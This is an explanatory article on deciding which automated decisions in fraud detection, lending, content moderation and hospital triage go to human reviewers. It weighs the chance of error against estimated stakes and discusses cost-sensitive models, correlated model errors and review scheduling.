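A default is a failure to repay. The exposure is what the borrower will owe at default, and the loss given default is the share of it that the lender won't get back, even after selling any collateral such as a house. Bank supervisors set rules for models that estimate these quantities. For routing, when software approves a loan, p is the probability of default and s is the loss given default times the exposure.

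A credit card's current balance can understate the lender's exposure at default, just as the first payment can understate the loss from a scam in stages. Suppose a customer owes £1,000 on a card with a £5,000 limit, has a 3% chance of default and would repay 20% of the debt afterwards. On today's balance, the expected loss is 3% × 80% × £1,000, or £24. But people in financial trouble often borrow more before they stop paying. If the lender expects the balance to reach £4,000 by then, the expected loss is £96.

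The formula covers only approvals. Refusing a good borrower has a different cost, and *Robust instance-dependent cost-sensitive classification* (De Vos, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to calculate it, taken from earlier work. The method counts the lost profit on the loan and a further cost, because the lender will lend the money to someone else, who may default.

### Training fraud models on the cost of each transaction

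A bank can build the loss into the fraud model instead of forecasting it separately. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner and colleagues trained models to minimise the total cost of missed frauds and investigations. A missed fraud cost the full amount of the transaction, A, and each investigation cost a fixed sum, c, whether or not it found fraud. The model should therefore flag a transaction when its probability of fraud exceeds c ÷ A, which is the routing rule p > t/s with the amount as the stakes.

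The researchers compared two ordinary methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, with versions trained on cost. They used two sets of data:

- The public card data cover two days in September 2013.
- A large bank supplied 31,763 transactions from September 2018 to July 2019, 506 of them fraudulent.

They split each set in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this process five times. All the models used the cut-off c ÷ A.

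On the public data, training on cost saved an average of €2,006 per test with logistic regression and €169 with boosted trees. On the bank's data, it saved €0.62 and €3.25 per transaction, respectively. Höppner and colleagues point out that €0.62 adds up for a bank that processes over 100,000 transactions a day. That probably overstates the gain, because a bank with fewer frauds has less to save. Frauds made up 1.6% of the bank's sample, while they cite a European fraud rate of 0.041% of the value of card transactions.

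The cost-trained logistic regression had the highest savings on the bank's data but the worst F1 score, so a bank that chose its model by F1 would have rejected it. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of frauds a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

All these savings assume that a missed fraud costs exactly the amount of the payment, which leaves out any other losses from the same scam. In the public data, a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. For a €1 payment with c at €10, the cut-off is 10, so the rule would not flag the payment even if the model put the probability of fraud at 1. Criminals often test stolen card details with a tiny purchase before making larger ones, so some of these payments may have been tests, but the data are too anonymised to tell. However, the method accepts any cost, so a bank could replace A with a forecast of the loss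 from the whole case.

#### The cut-off matters more than the training

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues ran a broader test in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, using nine public data sets: two on fraud, three on lending and four on marketing and customer loss. They trained logistic regressions, neural networks and boosted trees, each in an ordinary version and in versions that took costs into account. They then tried several ways of turning the models' probabilities into decisions.

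The table shows the average savings over the nine data sets. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model did no better than treating every case the same way.

| Model | Fixed cut-off of 50% | One cut-off based on average costs | A separate cut-off for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
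| Logistic regression trained on cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network trained on cost | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees trained on cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ordinary models with a separate cut-off for each case gave the best results. Training on cost helped a lot when the cut-off was poor, but with a good cut-off it helped only logistic regression, the simplest method. But on the bank data that Höppner and colleagues used, cost-trained boosted trees did clearly better than ordinary ones. The averages in this comparison mix fraud with very different problems, so the ordinary model may not always be the better choice for fraud.

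Training a model on cost distorts its probabilities. Vanderschueren and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The ordinary neural network scored 0.07 and the cost-trained one 0.23. This favours estimating the probability of an error separately from its cost, as the rule p × s > t does.

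Another method gives expensive cases more weight in training. When the researchers combined this with a separate cut-off for each case, the weighted neural network's savings were only 0.13, probably because cost was counted twice, once in the weights and once in the cut-off. After they recalibrated the network's probabilities, the savings rose to 0.36.

Researchers are still developing methods that train models directly to reduce the cost of decisions. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) addresses combinatorial problems, where such training often requires solving the optimisation problem repeatedly.

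### When the recorded losses are wrong

All of these methods learn from records of past losses, and the records contain mistakes and gaps. Staff mistype amounts or leave fields blank. According to UK Finance, victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened. Until someone discovers the scam, the payments look genuine in the data. Payments that the bank blocked have no recorded loss.

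A wrong loss in the training data can change how the model treats every later payment, whereas a wrong amount at the time of routing affects only one. De Vos and colleagues tested how much damage errors in the training data do. They began with 300 artificial cases, half of them positive (the class that stands for fraud), in which the cost of a mistake averaged about 20. They then either added one case with a cost of 400 or added random noise, averaging about 23, to every cost.

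| Savings on the artificial data | Clean costs | One outlier | Noisy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Trained on cost | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Trained on repaired costs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The cost-trained model did better than the ordinary model when the records were clean, but worse when they were flawed. The ordinary model never sees the costs in training, so errors in them can't affect it.

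The repair has three steps, which Empulse's *Robust Cost-Sensitive Classification (RobustCS)* now offers as part of an open-source software library:

1. Train a model to predict each case's cost from its other features. This model uses the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than the usual squared error, so a few extreme costs don't pull it far off course.
2. Flag any cost that is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its prediction, and replace it with the prediction. In the artificial data, this changed the outlier from 400 to 13.75.
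3. Train the cost-sensitive model on the repaired costs.

De Vos and colleagues also ran a test on the public card data. They picked one of the more than 200,000 training transactions at random, switched its label between fraud and genuine, and gave it a false cost. The cost-trained model's savings stayed at about 0.61 for false costs up to 100,000, then fell to 0.54 at 1 million, 0.41 at 10 million and 0.29 at 1 billion. With repaired costs, savings stayed at about 0.6 at every false cost.

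The damage on real data came from an absurdly large error, a cost of 1 million. About two-thirds of the frauds in this set were for less than €100, so a simple limit on the amount would have caught it. Widespread smaller errors seem a more realistic threat, but the researchers tested those only on the artificial data.

The comparison also understates how well the ordinary model can do. It saved only 0.13 on the card data because De Vos and colleagues gave every model a fixed cut-off of 50%, the setting in which ordinary models did badly in the nine-data-set comparison. A bank that worries about its records could train an ordinary fraud model, which ignores costs, and factor in the loss only when it routes a payment. The flawed records would then still affect its size model, but not its fraud probabilities.

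Repairing outliers automatically is risky for a stakes estimator because, as De Vos and colleagues note, outliers aren't necessarily errors. If a customer really lost £300,000 in a romance scam, the method would probably replace that loss with a more typical one, and the model would learn to underestimate such losses. Routing by stakes is supposed to catch these cases. Frauds are rare enough that a bank could have someone check the flagged records by hand and correct only the wrong ones.

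## How a wrong estimate lets a wrong decision through

Estimates of stakes can be far off. Half the view forecasts that Haimovich and colleagues tested missed by more than 56%, and in the example of the £200 transfer, a bank that counted only the first payment underestimated the loss by a factor of 46. Many errors of this size do no harm because the case goes to a reviewer anyway, but others remove the only check on a wrong decision. Which of these happens depends on how clearly the case deserved a review.

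### How far too low an estimate can be

The routing rule sends a case to a reviewer if p × s > t, where p is the chance that the automated decision is wrong, s is the harm if it is, and t is the cost of a review. The system has only an estimate of s. Suppose the true stakes justify a review, but the estimate is k times too low. The rule then compares p × s/k with t, and the case takes the fast path if

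**k ≥ p × s / t**

The right-hand side is the shortfall factor, which is how many times too low the estimate must be for the case to go unreviewed. It equals the expected harm of leaving the decision unreviewed, divided by the cost of a review. If the expected harm is 20 times the cost, the case still gets a review as long as the estimate is less than 20 times too low.

Suppose a bank's software is about to approve a payment that would cost £10,000 if it were fraudulent, and a review costs £5.

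| Chance that the approval is wrong (p) | Expected loss without review | Estimate needed for a review | Shortfall factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £2,000 | above £25 | 400 |
| 0.01 | £100 | above £500 | 20 |
| 0.001 | £10 | above £5,000 | 2 |

The more confident the primary model is in a wrong decision, the smaller the underestimate of the loss that lets the decision skip review. When the model gives the approval a 20% chance of being wrong, almost any estimate of the loss leads to a review. When it gives a 0.1% chance, estimating the loss at £5,000 instead of £10,000 is enough to prevent one. At 0.05%, even a perfect estimate wouldn't get the payment reviewed.

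Higher stakes restore some of the margin. If the payment would lose £1 million, the shortfall factor at p = 0.001 is 200. But this helps only if the estimator can identify a £1 million loss as unusually large, and its training data will contain few losses of that size.

### The chance of losing a case

Real estimates vary, so the useful question is how often the error is larger than the shortfall factor. Suppose the natural logarithm of (estimate ÷ truth) follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The estimate is then as likely to be too high as too low, and the chance that the case loses its review is

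**chance of a miss = Φ(−ln(p × s / t) ÷ σ)**

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. About two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth when σ = 1, and within a factor of 7.4 when σ = 2.

| p | Shortfall factor | Chance of a miss, σ = 1 | Chance of a miss, σ = 2 | Average loss from misses, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | about 1 in a billion | 0.1% | £2.70 |
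| 0.01 | 20 | 0.1% | 7% | £6.40 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 24% | 36% | £1.80 |

The last column is the chance of a miss multiplied by what a review would have been worth, which is the expected loss minus the £5 cost of the review. It is an average over all payments of that kind. The estimator misses more than a third of the payments in the bottom row, but this costs little because reviewing them was worth only £5 each. The middle row is the most expensive because misses are fairly common and each one costs £95 on average.

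For comparison, the median error of the Facebook forecasts corresponds to a σ of about 0.9 if the errors follow this curve. They may not, because a post that a celebrity shares can exceed its forecast by a factor of 1,000, and a bell curve with σ = 0.9 would almost never produce an error that large.

The curve also applies only if the estimator does not tend to underestimate. If it typically gives half the true figure, it will miss half the payments in the bottom row, whatever σ is.

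### When p is also too low

The small losses in the bottom row depend on p being accurate, but p is also an estimate, and underestimates of p and s multiply. If p is too low by a factor of a and s is too low by a factor of b, the case goes unreviewed when a × b reaches the true value of p × s / t.

Suppose the true chance that the £10,000 payment is fraudulent is 20%, but the primary model puts it at 0.1%. The payment should have a shortfall factor of 400, but the model's estimate is 200 times too low, which reduces the factor to 2. With σ = 2, the payment has the same 36% chance of missing its review as before, but each miss now costs £1,995 on average instead of £5. Averaged over all such payments, the loss rises from £1.80 to about £730.

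In hindsight, p was too low for every confident error. Even a well-calibrated model makes some of these errors, and the rule should treat them like correct decisions with the same score. But a poorly calibrated model may assign a p of 0.1% to a group of decisions that are wrong 20% of the time. The rule then uses a p that is too low for every decision in the group, and nothing warns the estimator.

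Groups like this exist in practice. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. It tested them on five datasets of photos, X-rays and texts in which earlier work had found that models rely on misleading clues. In every dataset, the group on which the model did worst had an unusually large share of confident mistakes.

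One task was to find pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

Raising the confidence threshold should leave mostly correct answers. When models compared pairs of sentences, raising it until the model answered only half the questions increased accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On celebrity photos labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so the model was more likely to be wrong about those people when it was more confident.

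*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which predictive uncertainty tends to concentrate in some under-represented groups, so more of their cases go to human reviewers. Since either problem can occur, an organisation can't assume that its model will report high uncertainty for under-represented groups. It has to check whether the model's stated confidence matches its error rate in each group.

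### When both models are wrong about the same cases

The number of wrong decisions an estimator lets through depends on its accuracy on the cases the primary model gets wrong, not on its overall accuracy.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 high-stakes cases and the primary model gets 200 of them wrong. The estimator correctly labels 9,000 of the 10,000 as high-stakes, and a reviewer corrects any errors among those. This 90% is generous, since nurses using the Emergency Severity Index gave only 65.9% of critically ill patients one of the top two levels.

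| | Errors fall independently | Errors fall together |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes cases the estimator recognises | 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Primary model's errors the estimator recognises | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Wrong decisions that no one reviews | 20 | 100 |

The estimator recognises 90% of high-stakes cases in both columns, so a test of the estimator alone would give both the same score. But if it recognises only half of the cases that the primary model gets wrong, five times as many wrong decisions go unreviewed.

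Even a measure designed to detect shared errors can make the problem look small. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain a standard one called error consistency:

**(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Two models agree on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen by chance, given each model's accuracy. In the right-hand column, both models are right on 8,900 cases and both are wrong on 100, so they agree on 90%, compared with 88.4% expected by chance. Error consistency is therefore 0.016 ÷ 0.116, or about 0.14, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Even if the estimator missed all 200 of the primary model's errors, the score would be only 0.31. For routing, the estimator's success rate on the primary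 model's errors is more informative.

#### Evidence that separate systems share mistakes

Engineers have known for decades that building two systems separately doesn't make their errors independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, then ran every version on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such tests would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

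Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

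Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools from several companies. They ran a million tests on 48 programs that had passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every program had to follow.

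The programs were written in Pascal, Python and Rust, but using different languages did little to make them fail on different tests. Shape of Code found 426 tests on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. There were only 429 joint failures in total, so there must have been at least 416 tests on which two or more programs in each language failed.

Language models also often give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even ones from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models'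 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Researchers disagree about how much the errors that models share matter in practice. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which models markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI removes errors specific to one model faster than shared errors. But it also cites Gorecki and Hardt (2025), who found that models still differ substantially and that people are rarely rejected by every model and left with no recourse.

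All of these comparisons involve systems doing the same job. A primary model and a stakes estimator usually do different jobs, which should make their errors less alike. A classifier uses the words of a post, while a reach forecast depends mostly on the author's record and the post's early views, so a joke that the classifier gets wrong won't necessarily make the forecast wrong. Errors probably overlap more when the estimator predicts severity. In the system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe, Meta predicts severity from the scores of the same risk models it uses to judge whether a post breaks the rules.

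#### Why a case can fool both models

A decision model and the model that estimates the stakes can fail together when they use the same inputs. If a hospital trained its diagnostic model and its stakes estimator on the same X-rays, both could treat a missing chest tube as a sign of health. The diagnostic model would report no fluid, and the estimator would rank the patient as low priority.

More data won't always fix this. Lykouris and Weng assume that the software's only information about a post is its type, meaning the features it extracts, and that actual harm varies among posts of the same type. Even with unlimited data, the software can't identify the dangerous post in a mostly harmless type. A second model that uses the same features can't identify it either.

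Another cause is a shortage of examples, for instance in a language that few reviewers speak. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Automated classifiers did particularly badly on non-European languages. The team then simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement in the first ten minutes, a stand-in for reach. With about 1,000 moderators, the queue prevented a large share of people's exposure to hate speech in German. A similar result in Arabic took at least ten times as many moderators, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the software was worse at detecting hate in them.

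The study found that detection was weak in those languages but did not test whether reach forecasts are also worse. But a platform with few reviewed posts in a language has little data for training any model of severity. Its models can then give a threat in that language low estimates for both its chance of breaking the rules and its severity.

In hospitals, a wrong triage estimate can cause a wrong decision. A doctor who sees that a patient was triaged at level 4 may look less hard for a serious illness. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* lists the triage label among the early information that can influence a later diagnosis too much. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of patients whom doctors send home from the low-acuity part of an emergency department but would have admitted from the high-acuity part.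 It doesn't measure how often this happens.

Some serious cases also look mild to any observer who knows only the typical signs. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health chatbot on invented patients. In 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the chatbot never ranked the urgency too low. It ranked other emergencies too low in 33 responses, 28 of which were about asthma attacks. Its explanations mentioned rising carbon dioxide in the blood as an early warning sign, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. If a hospital had the same system rate both a case's urgency and its confidence in that rating, one misreading would probably affect both.

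An adversary can look for cases that fool both the primary model and the stakes estimator. A fraudster who wants £10,000 can make each payment look genuine and keep the amounts small. If the primary model puts the chance of fraud at 0.1% and a review costs £5, the bank reviews only payments above £5,000, so two payments of £5,000 avoid review. If the model had put the chance at 20%, the fraudster would have needed 400 payments of £25. Fooling the primary model therefore makes it much easier to fool a stakes estimator that looks at one payment at a time.

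### Why the highest estimates are usually too high

Overestimating a decision's stakes wastes reviewers' time, and overestimates concentrate at the top of the review queue. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are really good.

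Suppose three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler acknowledged in a 2007 correction that their first figures for this were wrong. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.21.

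The overestimate also grows with the number of options. The highest of 30 estimates with the same true value is about two standard deviations too high on average, and a review queue picks from thousands of cases.

In an invented example, 1,000 posts will each get 1,000 more views, and a model forecasts those views with random errors of σ = 1 in the natural log. Each post has a 2% chance of breaking the rules, and a review takes reviewer time worth 200 views, so a post is reviewed only if its forecast is above 10,000 views. About 11 of the 1,000 posts will pass that threshold by chance, with forecasts averaging about 15,000 views. Reviewing each one will prevent 20 views of rule-breaking content on average, a tenth of what the reviewer's time is worth. A post that will really get 20,000 views has only a 76% chance of being reviewed. On a real platform, the posts at the top of the queue differ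 more in their true reach, so less reviewer time would be wasted.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, points out that picking the highest estimate may still be the best available choice, but it's a mistake to expect the value to be as high as estimated. Even if reviewers keep finding that posts forecast to go viral had small audiences, the forecasts may still be useful for ranking.

Engineers also should not correct the whole model based on the reviewed cases alone. In the example, the forecasts for those cases are about 15 times too high. If engineers divided every forecast by 15, a case with a shortfall factor of 20 would lose its review after an underestimate of only 1.3 times. Selection has the opposite effect on the fast path. If the forecasts are unbiased, the cases with the lowest forecasts will on average have higher stakes than the model predicted.

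Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the average for similar cases, and moves less reliable estimates further. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a recent method of this kind, which Meta has evaluated, reduces bias more than existing methods do.

The adjustment also lowers the estimates of exceptional cases. Suppose the natural logarithms of the true stakes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimator's errors on that scale do too. The adjustment moves each estimate halfway to the typical value on the logarithmic scale, then multiplies it by 2.7 because the rule uses average harm, which is higher than typical harm. A case with 55 times the typical stakes will usually get an adjusted estimate of about 20 times, which is 2.7 times too low and enough for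 a case with a shortfall factor of 2 to miss review.

An estimator with imperfect information will make at least one of two errors. If its estimates are right on average for cases with the same true stakes, the highest estimates will be too high. Adjusting them to be right on average for cases with the same estimate makes them too low for the cases with the highest true stakes. The routing rule works best with the adjusted estimates, because it has to decide between cases that look alike at the time, but an organisation that uses them should expect to underestimate its worst cases.

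### Whether two imperfect filters are better than one

A flawed estimator can still be better than none. In the example of 10,000 high-stakes cases, the primary model makes 200 errors. If it was confident in all 200, routing by uncertainty would send none of them to a reviewer. An estimator that catches only half would reduce the wrong decisions to 100, even though its errors are strongly related to the primary model's.

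Experiments with duplicate programs support this. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not rule out the method, but that it may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs in every possible group of three and took the majority output. This cut the average number of failures in a million tests by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one test in the million.

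Whether the reply holds for routing depends on three conditions.

**The estimator has to find the primary model's errors more often than chance.** Suppose the 10,000 cases are part of a million decisions, and reviewers can check 20,000 of them. Choosing at random would catch about four of the 200 errors, so an estimator that catches 100 in the same reviewing time is worth having. It would do worse than chance only if it ranked the primary model's errors below other cases. This is unlikely overall but possible within a group, such as the patients who had no chest tube, if both models rely on the same misleading clue.

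**A low estimate must not cancel a review that would have happened anyway.** According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish State Railways controlled signals with two separate programs and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed. One working program was enough to make the system safe. The product p × s lacks this protection because a very low value of either number can make the product low even when the other is high.

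Suppose a bank reviews every payment with at least a 10% chance of fraud, then switches to the product rule. A customer sends £20 to a scammer who will eventually take £10,000, and the primary model puts the chance of fraud at 20%. The old rule would have sent the payment to a reviewer. Under the product rule, an estimator that uses only the payment amount puts the stakes at £20, so the expected loss is 20% × £20 = £4. That is less than the £5 cost of a review, so the payment goes through unreviewed. Adding the estimator has created a miss because its estimate is 500 times too low, which exceeds the shortfall factor of 400.

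Majority voting can also let bad judgements outweigh good ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. A routing system could make use of that one correct answer by sending a case to a person whenever any model flagged it, but reviewers would then also have to handle every false alarm from all 15.

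An organisation should not weaken its primary model because it expects the estimator to catch the extra errors. If managers believe that the estimator catches 90% of errors, they may switch to a cheaper primary model that makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 high-stakes cases instead of 200. They would expect 100 wrong decisions to go unreviewed. If the estimator catches only half of the errors, 500 will go unreviewed, which is more than the 200 that the original model would have made with no estimator.

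## Limiting the damage when the estimate is wrong

Every stakes estimator will underestimate some serious cases, so an organisation has to design its review system to cope with those errors. It can update the estimate as evidence arrives, lean towards caution, ignore the estimate for some kinds of case, slow the harm while a case waits, or let people overrule the estimate. Each of these has drawbacks, usually taking up reviewers' time or delaying a lawful post or genuine payment.

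### Estimating again, and sometimes waiting

A low first forecast doesn't have to be final, because an hour later the platform also knows how fast the post is spreading.

In the opening example, post B misses its review if the platform first forecasts 5,000 views instead of the 50,000 it will get. Suppose the platform forecasts again after 3,000 views and now expects 40,000 more. With p at 0.02, p × s rises from 100 to 800, well above the review threshold of 200, so the post goes to a reviewer, who can still prevent most of the views. This works only if the system keeps scoring posts already on the fast path. Scoring each post again at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 views would take little computation, since most posts never reach 1,000.

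More forecasts also mean more false alarms. With errors of σ = 1, each forecast for a post that will get 1,000 views has about a 1% chance of exceeding 10,000. If the platform made a new forecast every hour for a day and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed 10,000 would be about 23%. Errors on the same post are usually related, so the real chance would be lower.

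#### The Text and Video example

If new evidence is on its way, the platform may do better to delay reviewing a post, even when the forecast is high. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Caner Gocmen, Thodoris Lykouris, Deeksha Sinha and Wentao Weng, 2025, revised August 2026) works out when waiting is better.

The paper's example has one reviewer, who can read one post per period. One Text post and one Video post arrive each period. The loss from leaving a post unreviewed is the number of views it gets.

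- A Text post gets 2 views in each of five periods, or 10 in total.
- Half the Video posts, called BlueVideo, get 3 views in their first period and none afterwards.
- The other half, called RedVideo, get 3 views in their first period and 6 in each of the next four, or 27 in total.

Nobody can tell a BlueVideo from a RedVideo until its second period.

Platforms commonly rank posts by current views or by expected remaining views. Both rules put a new Video ahead of a Text post, because it has 3 current views against 2 and 15 expected views against 10. The reviewer therefore spends every period on the new Video and never reads a Text post, so the unreviewed Text posts get 10 views per period. Half of the reviewer's work is wasted on BlueVideos, which would have got almost no more views without review.

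Letting each Video run for one period is better. If it turns out to be a RedVideo, the reviewer reads it then, and otherwise reads the new Text post. Every Video now adds 3 views to the loss, and half the Text posts go unread, adding 10 views each, so the average loss is 3 + 5 = 8 views per period, a fifth less than before.

#### Putting a price on a review

To find such policies in general, Gocmen and colleagues treat each post as a version of the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last decides each day whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. Reviewing a post is like buying, and leaving it for another period is like renting. The lowest expected cost of a post is

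**V = min(γ, c + future V)**

Here γ is the price of a review, c is the cost of leaving the post unreviewed for one more period, and future V is the average of V over the states the post might be in next period. The price works like t in the routing rule, but the algorithm calculates it from how many posts arrive and how many the reviewers can read. The algorithm then sends reviewers the posts with the highest c + future V.

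In the example, the price of a review is 10 views. A new video has c = 3. Next period it will be worth nothing if it is blue, and the platform can have it reviewed for 10 views if it is red, so its future V is 5.

| Post | Views this period | Expected remaining views | c + future V |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Video | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| New Text | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| RedVideo in its second period | 6 | 24 | 16 |

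The last column gives the better policy, with a known RedVideo first, then a new Text post, then a new Video.

Gocmen and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall against the best possible policy grows roughly as the square root of the system's size. When a platform has far more posts than reviewers can read, the shortfall becomes a negligible share of the total loss as the platform grows. The proof assumes that the platform knows the probabilities of each post's possible futures, but no platform knows them.

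#### The practical version

Calculating future V for billions of posts would be very expensive, so the researchers also propose a simpler index:

**index = p × (views in the last period + predicted value of min(γ, remaining views))**

The prediction counts a post's remaining views only up to γ. The platform can still have a post reviewed later if it takes off, so views beyond γ shouldn't count fully today. With γ at zero, the index ranks posts by current views, and with a very large γ it ranks them by total expected views. In the Text and Video example, the index gives the same three numbers as the full method.

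Gocmen and colleagues tested the index in a simulation on 14,041 YouTube videos, using each video's daily views for between 119 and 237 days. They trained the forecasting model on half of the videos and drew new arrivals from the other half, about 100 a day for 500 days. Reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the new arrivals. They set γ at 9.9 million views, a total that only 1% of the training videos exceeded.

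The index led to at least 3.6% fewer views of rule-breaking videos than existing rules, which rank by probability alone, by probability times recent views, or by probability times expected remaining views. It matched either of the two rules that use views with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. A version given the actual future views, capped in the same way, did far better than the index and all the existing rules. Better forecasts might close some of that gap, but some of it comes from chance that no forecast can remove.

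Capping also made the forecasting model easier to train. On unseen videos, its root mean squared error was about 416,000 views with the cap and 1.87 million without it. Part of that improvement is automatic, because forecasts of capped view counts can't be off by hundreds of millions.

The simulation is limited evidence about content moderation. The view counts are real, but the researchers drew each video's probability of rule-breaking at random, evenly between 0 and 1 and regardless of its views. Half the videos therefore broke the rules on average, and only about 2% had a p below 0.02, so the results are weak evidence about confident errors. The simulation also measures time in days, and waiting a day gains much less when a post gets 70% of its views on the first day, like the one in the earlier forecasting example.

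The advantage remained in further simulations with invented view patterns and with random errors in the probabilities, though it was smaller for online adverts. Nobody has published a live test. Gocmen and Sinha work at Meta, Lykouris at MIT and Weng at the University of Michigan, and a research agreement between MIT and Meta funded the work. Meta would benefit from needing fewer reviewers, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

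#### When waiting pays

The same reasoning applies to the routing rule. Suppose a post with p = 0.02 will get 500 views in the next hour, then has a 90% chance of 1,000 more views and a 10% chance of 200,000 more. The forecast is 21,400 views, so p × s is 428 and the rule sends the post to a reviewer immediately, at a cost of 200.

If the platform instead waits an hour and reviews the post only if it takes off, the average cost is 48:

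- 10 for the views in the first hour (0.02 × 500)
- 18 for the 90% chance that the post stays small and goes unreviewed (0.9 × 0.02 × 1,000)
- 20 for the 10% chance that it needs a review (0.1 × 200)

Waiting remains cheaper as long as the first hour brings fewer than about 8,100 views. Above that, the platform loses more in that hour than it saves on reviews.

A bank has less time to wait, because a transfer may be impossible to recover within minutes. It can still make a new forecast at each payment, using earlier payments to the same person as evidence about later ones. In a scam, this protects the later money but not the first £200. A hospital can recheck the vital signs of people in its waiting room, but the delay itself harms a patient with a stroke.

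### Cautious forecasts and capped forecasts

An organisation that can't revise its forecast later has to build caution into the first one. One way is to forecast a high quantile instead of the average, such as the 90th percentile, which the true stakes should exceed in only one case out of ten. Engineers train a model to predict the 90th percentile by penalising each pound of underestimate nine times as heavily as each pound of overestimate.

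If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with σ = 1, the 90th percentile is about 3.6 times the median and 2.2 times the average. When every case is equally uncertain, switching from the average to the 90th percentile therefore multiplies every forecast by 2.2. This sends more cases to review, just as cutting t by more than half would, but it doesn't change the order of a queue. The order changes only when some cases are more uncertain than others.

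The next table uses the earlier example of a bank where each review costs £5, a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and σ = 2. A payment that would lose £10,000 is worth reviewing, and one that would lose £100 isn't. The bank's typical forecast is the median, so the bank multiplies it by 7.4 to get the average and by 13 to get the 90th percentile.

| Forecast used | £10,000 payments that miss review | £100 payments that get one |
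|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% | 21% |
| Average | 0.6% | 58% |
| 90th percentile | 0.3% | 68% |

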